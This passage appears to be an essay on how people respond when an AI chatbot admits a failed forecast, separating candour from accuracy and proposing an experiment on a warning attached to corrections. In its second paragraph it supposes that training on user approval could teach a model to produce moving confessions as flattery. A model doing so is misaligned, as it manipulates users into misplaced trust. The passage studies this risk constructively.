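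She wrongly assumes that candour and accuracy go together. A source can be honest about its errors and still have no idea what will happen. If a company trains its model to admit every failed forecast, people also can no longer use the admission to tell good forecasters from bad ones. The content of the full correction works against her mistake, because someone who believes the chatbot had no basis for its promise should trust it less on such matters than she did after the miss alone. In the experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, first-person hedges made people agree with an AI search engine less, which suggests that candour doesn't always invite deference. But those hedges came with the answers, and an admission after a failure could have a different effect.

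Training on user approval could make the problem worse. If people give moving confessions a thumbs-up, a model may learn to produce them as a form of flattery. A plain correction is less likely to have this effect, and it could include a warning such as "Admitting this doesn't make my next prediction any more reliable." An experimenter could test the warning by adding it to half of the corrections and then offering everyone another baseless forecast. If the warning works, people who read it should be less likely to act on the new forecast than people who didn't.
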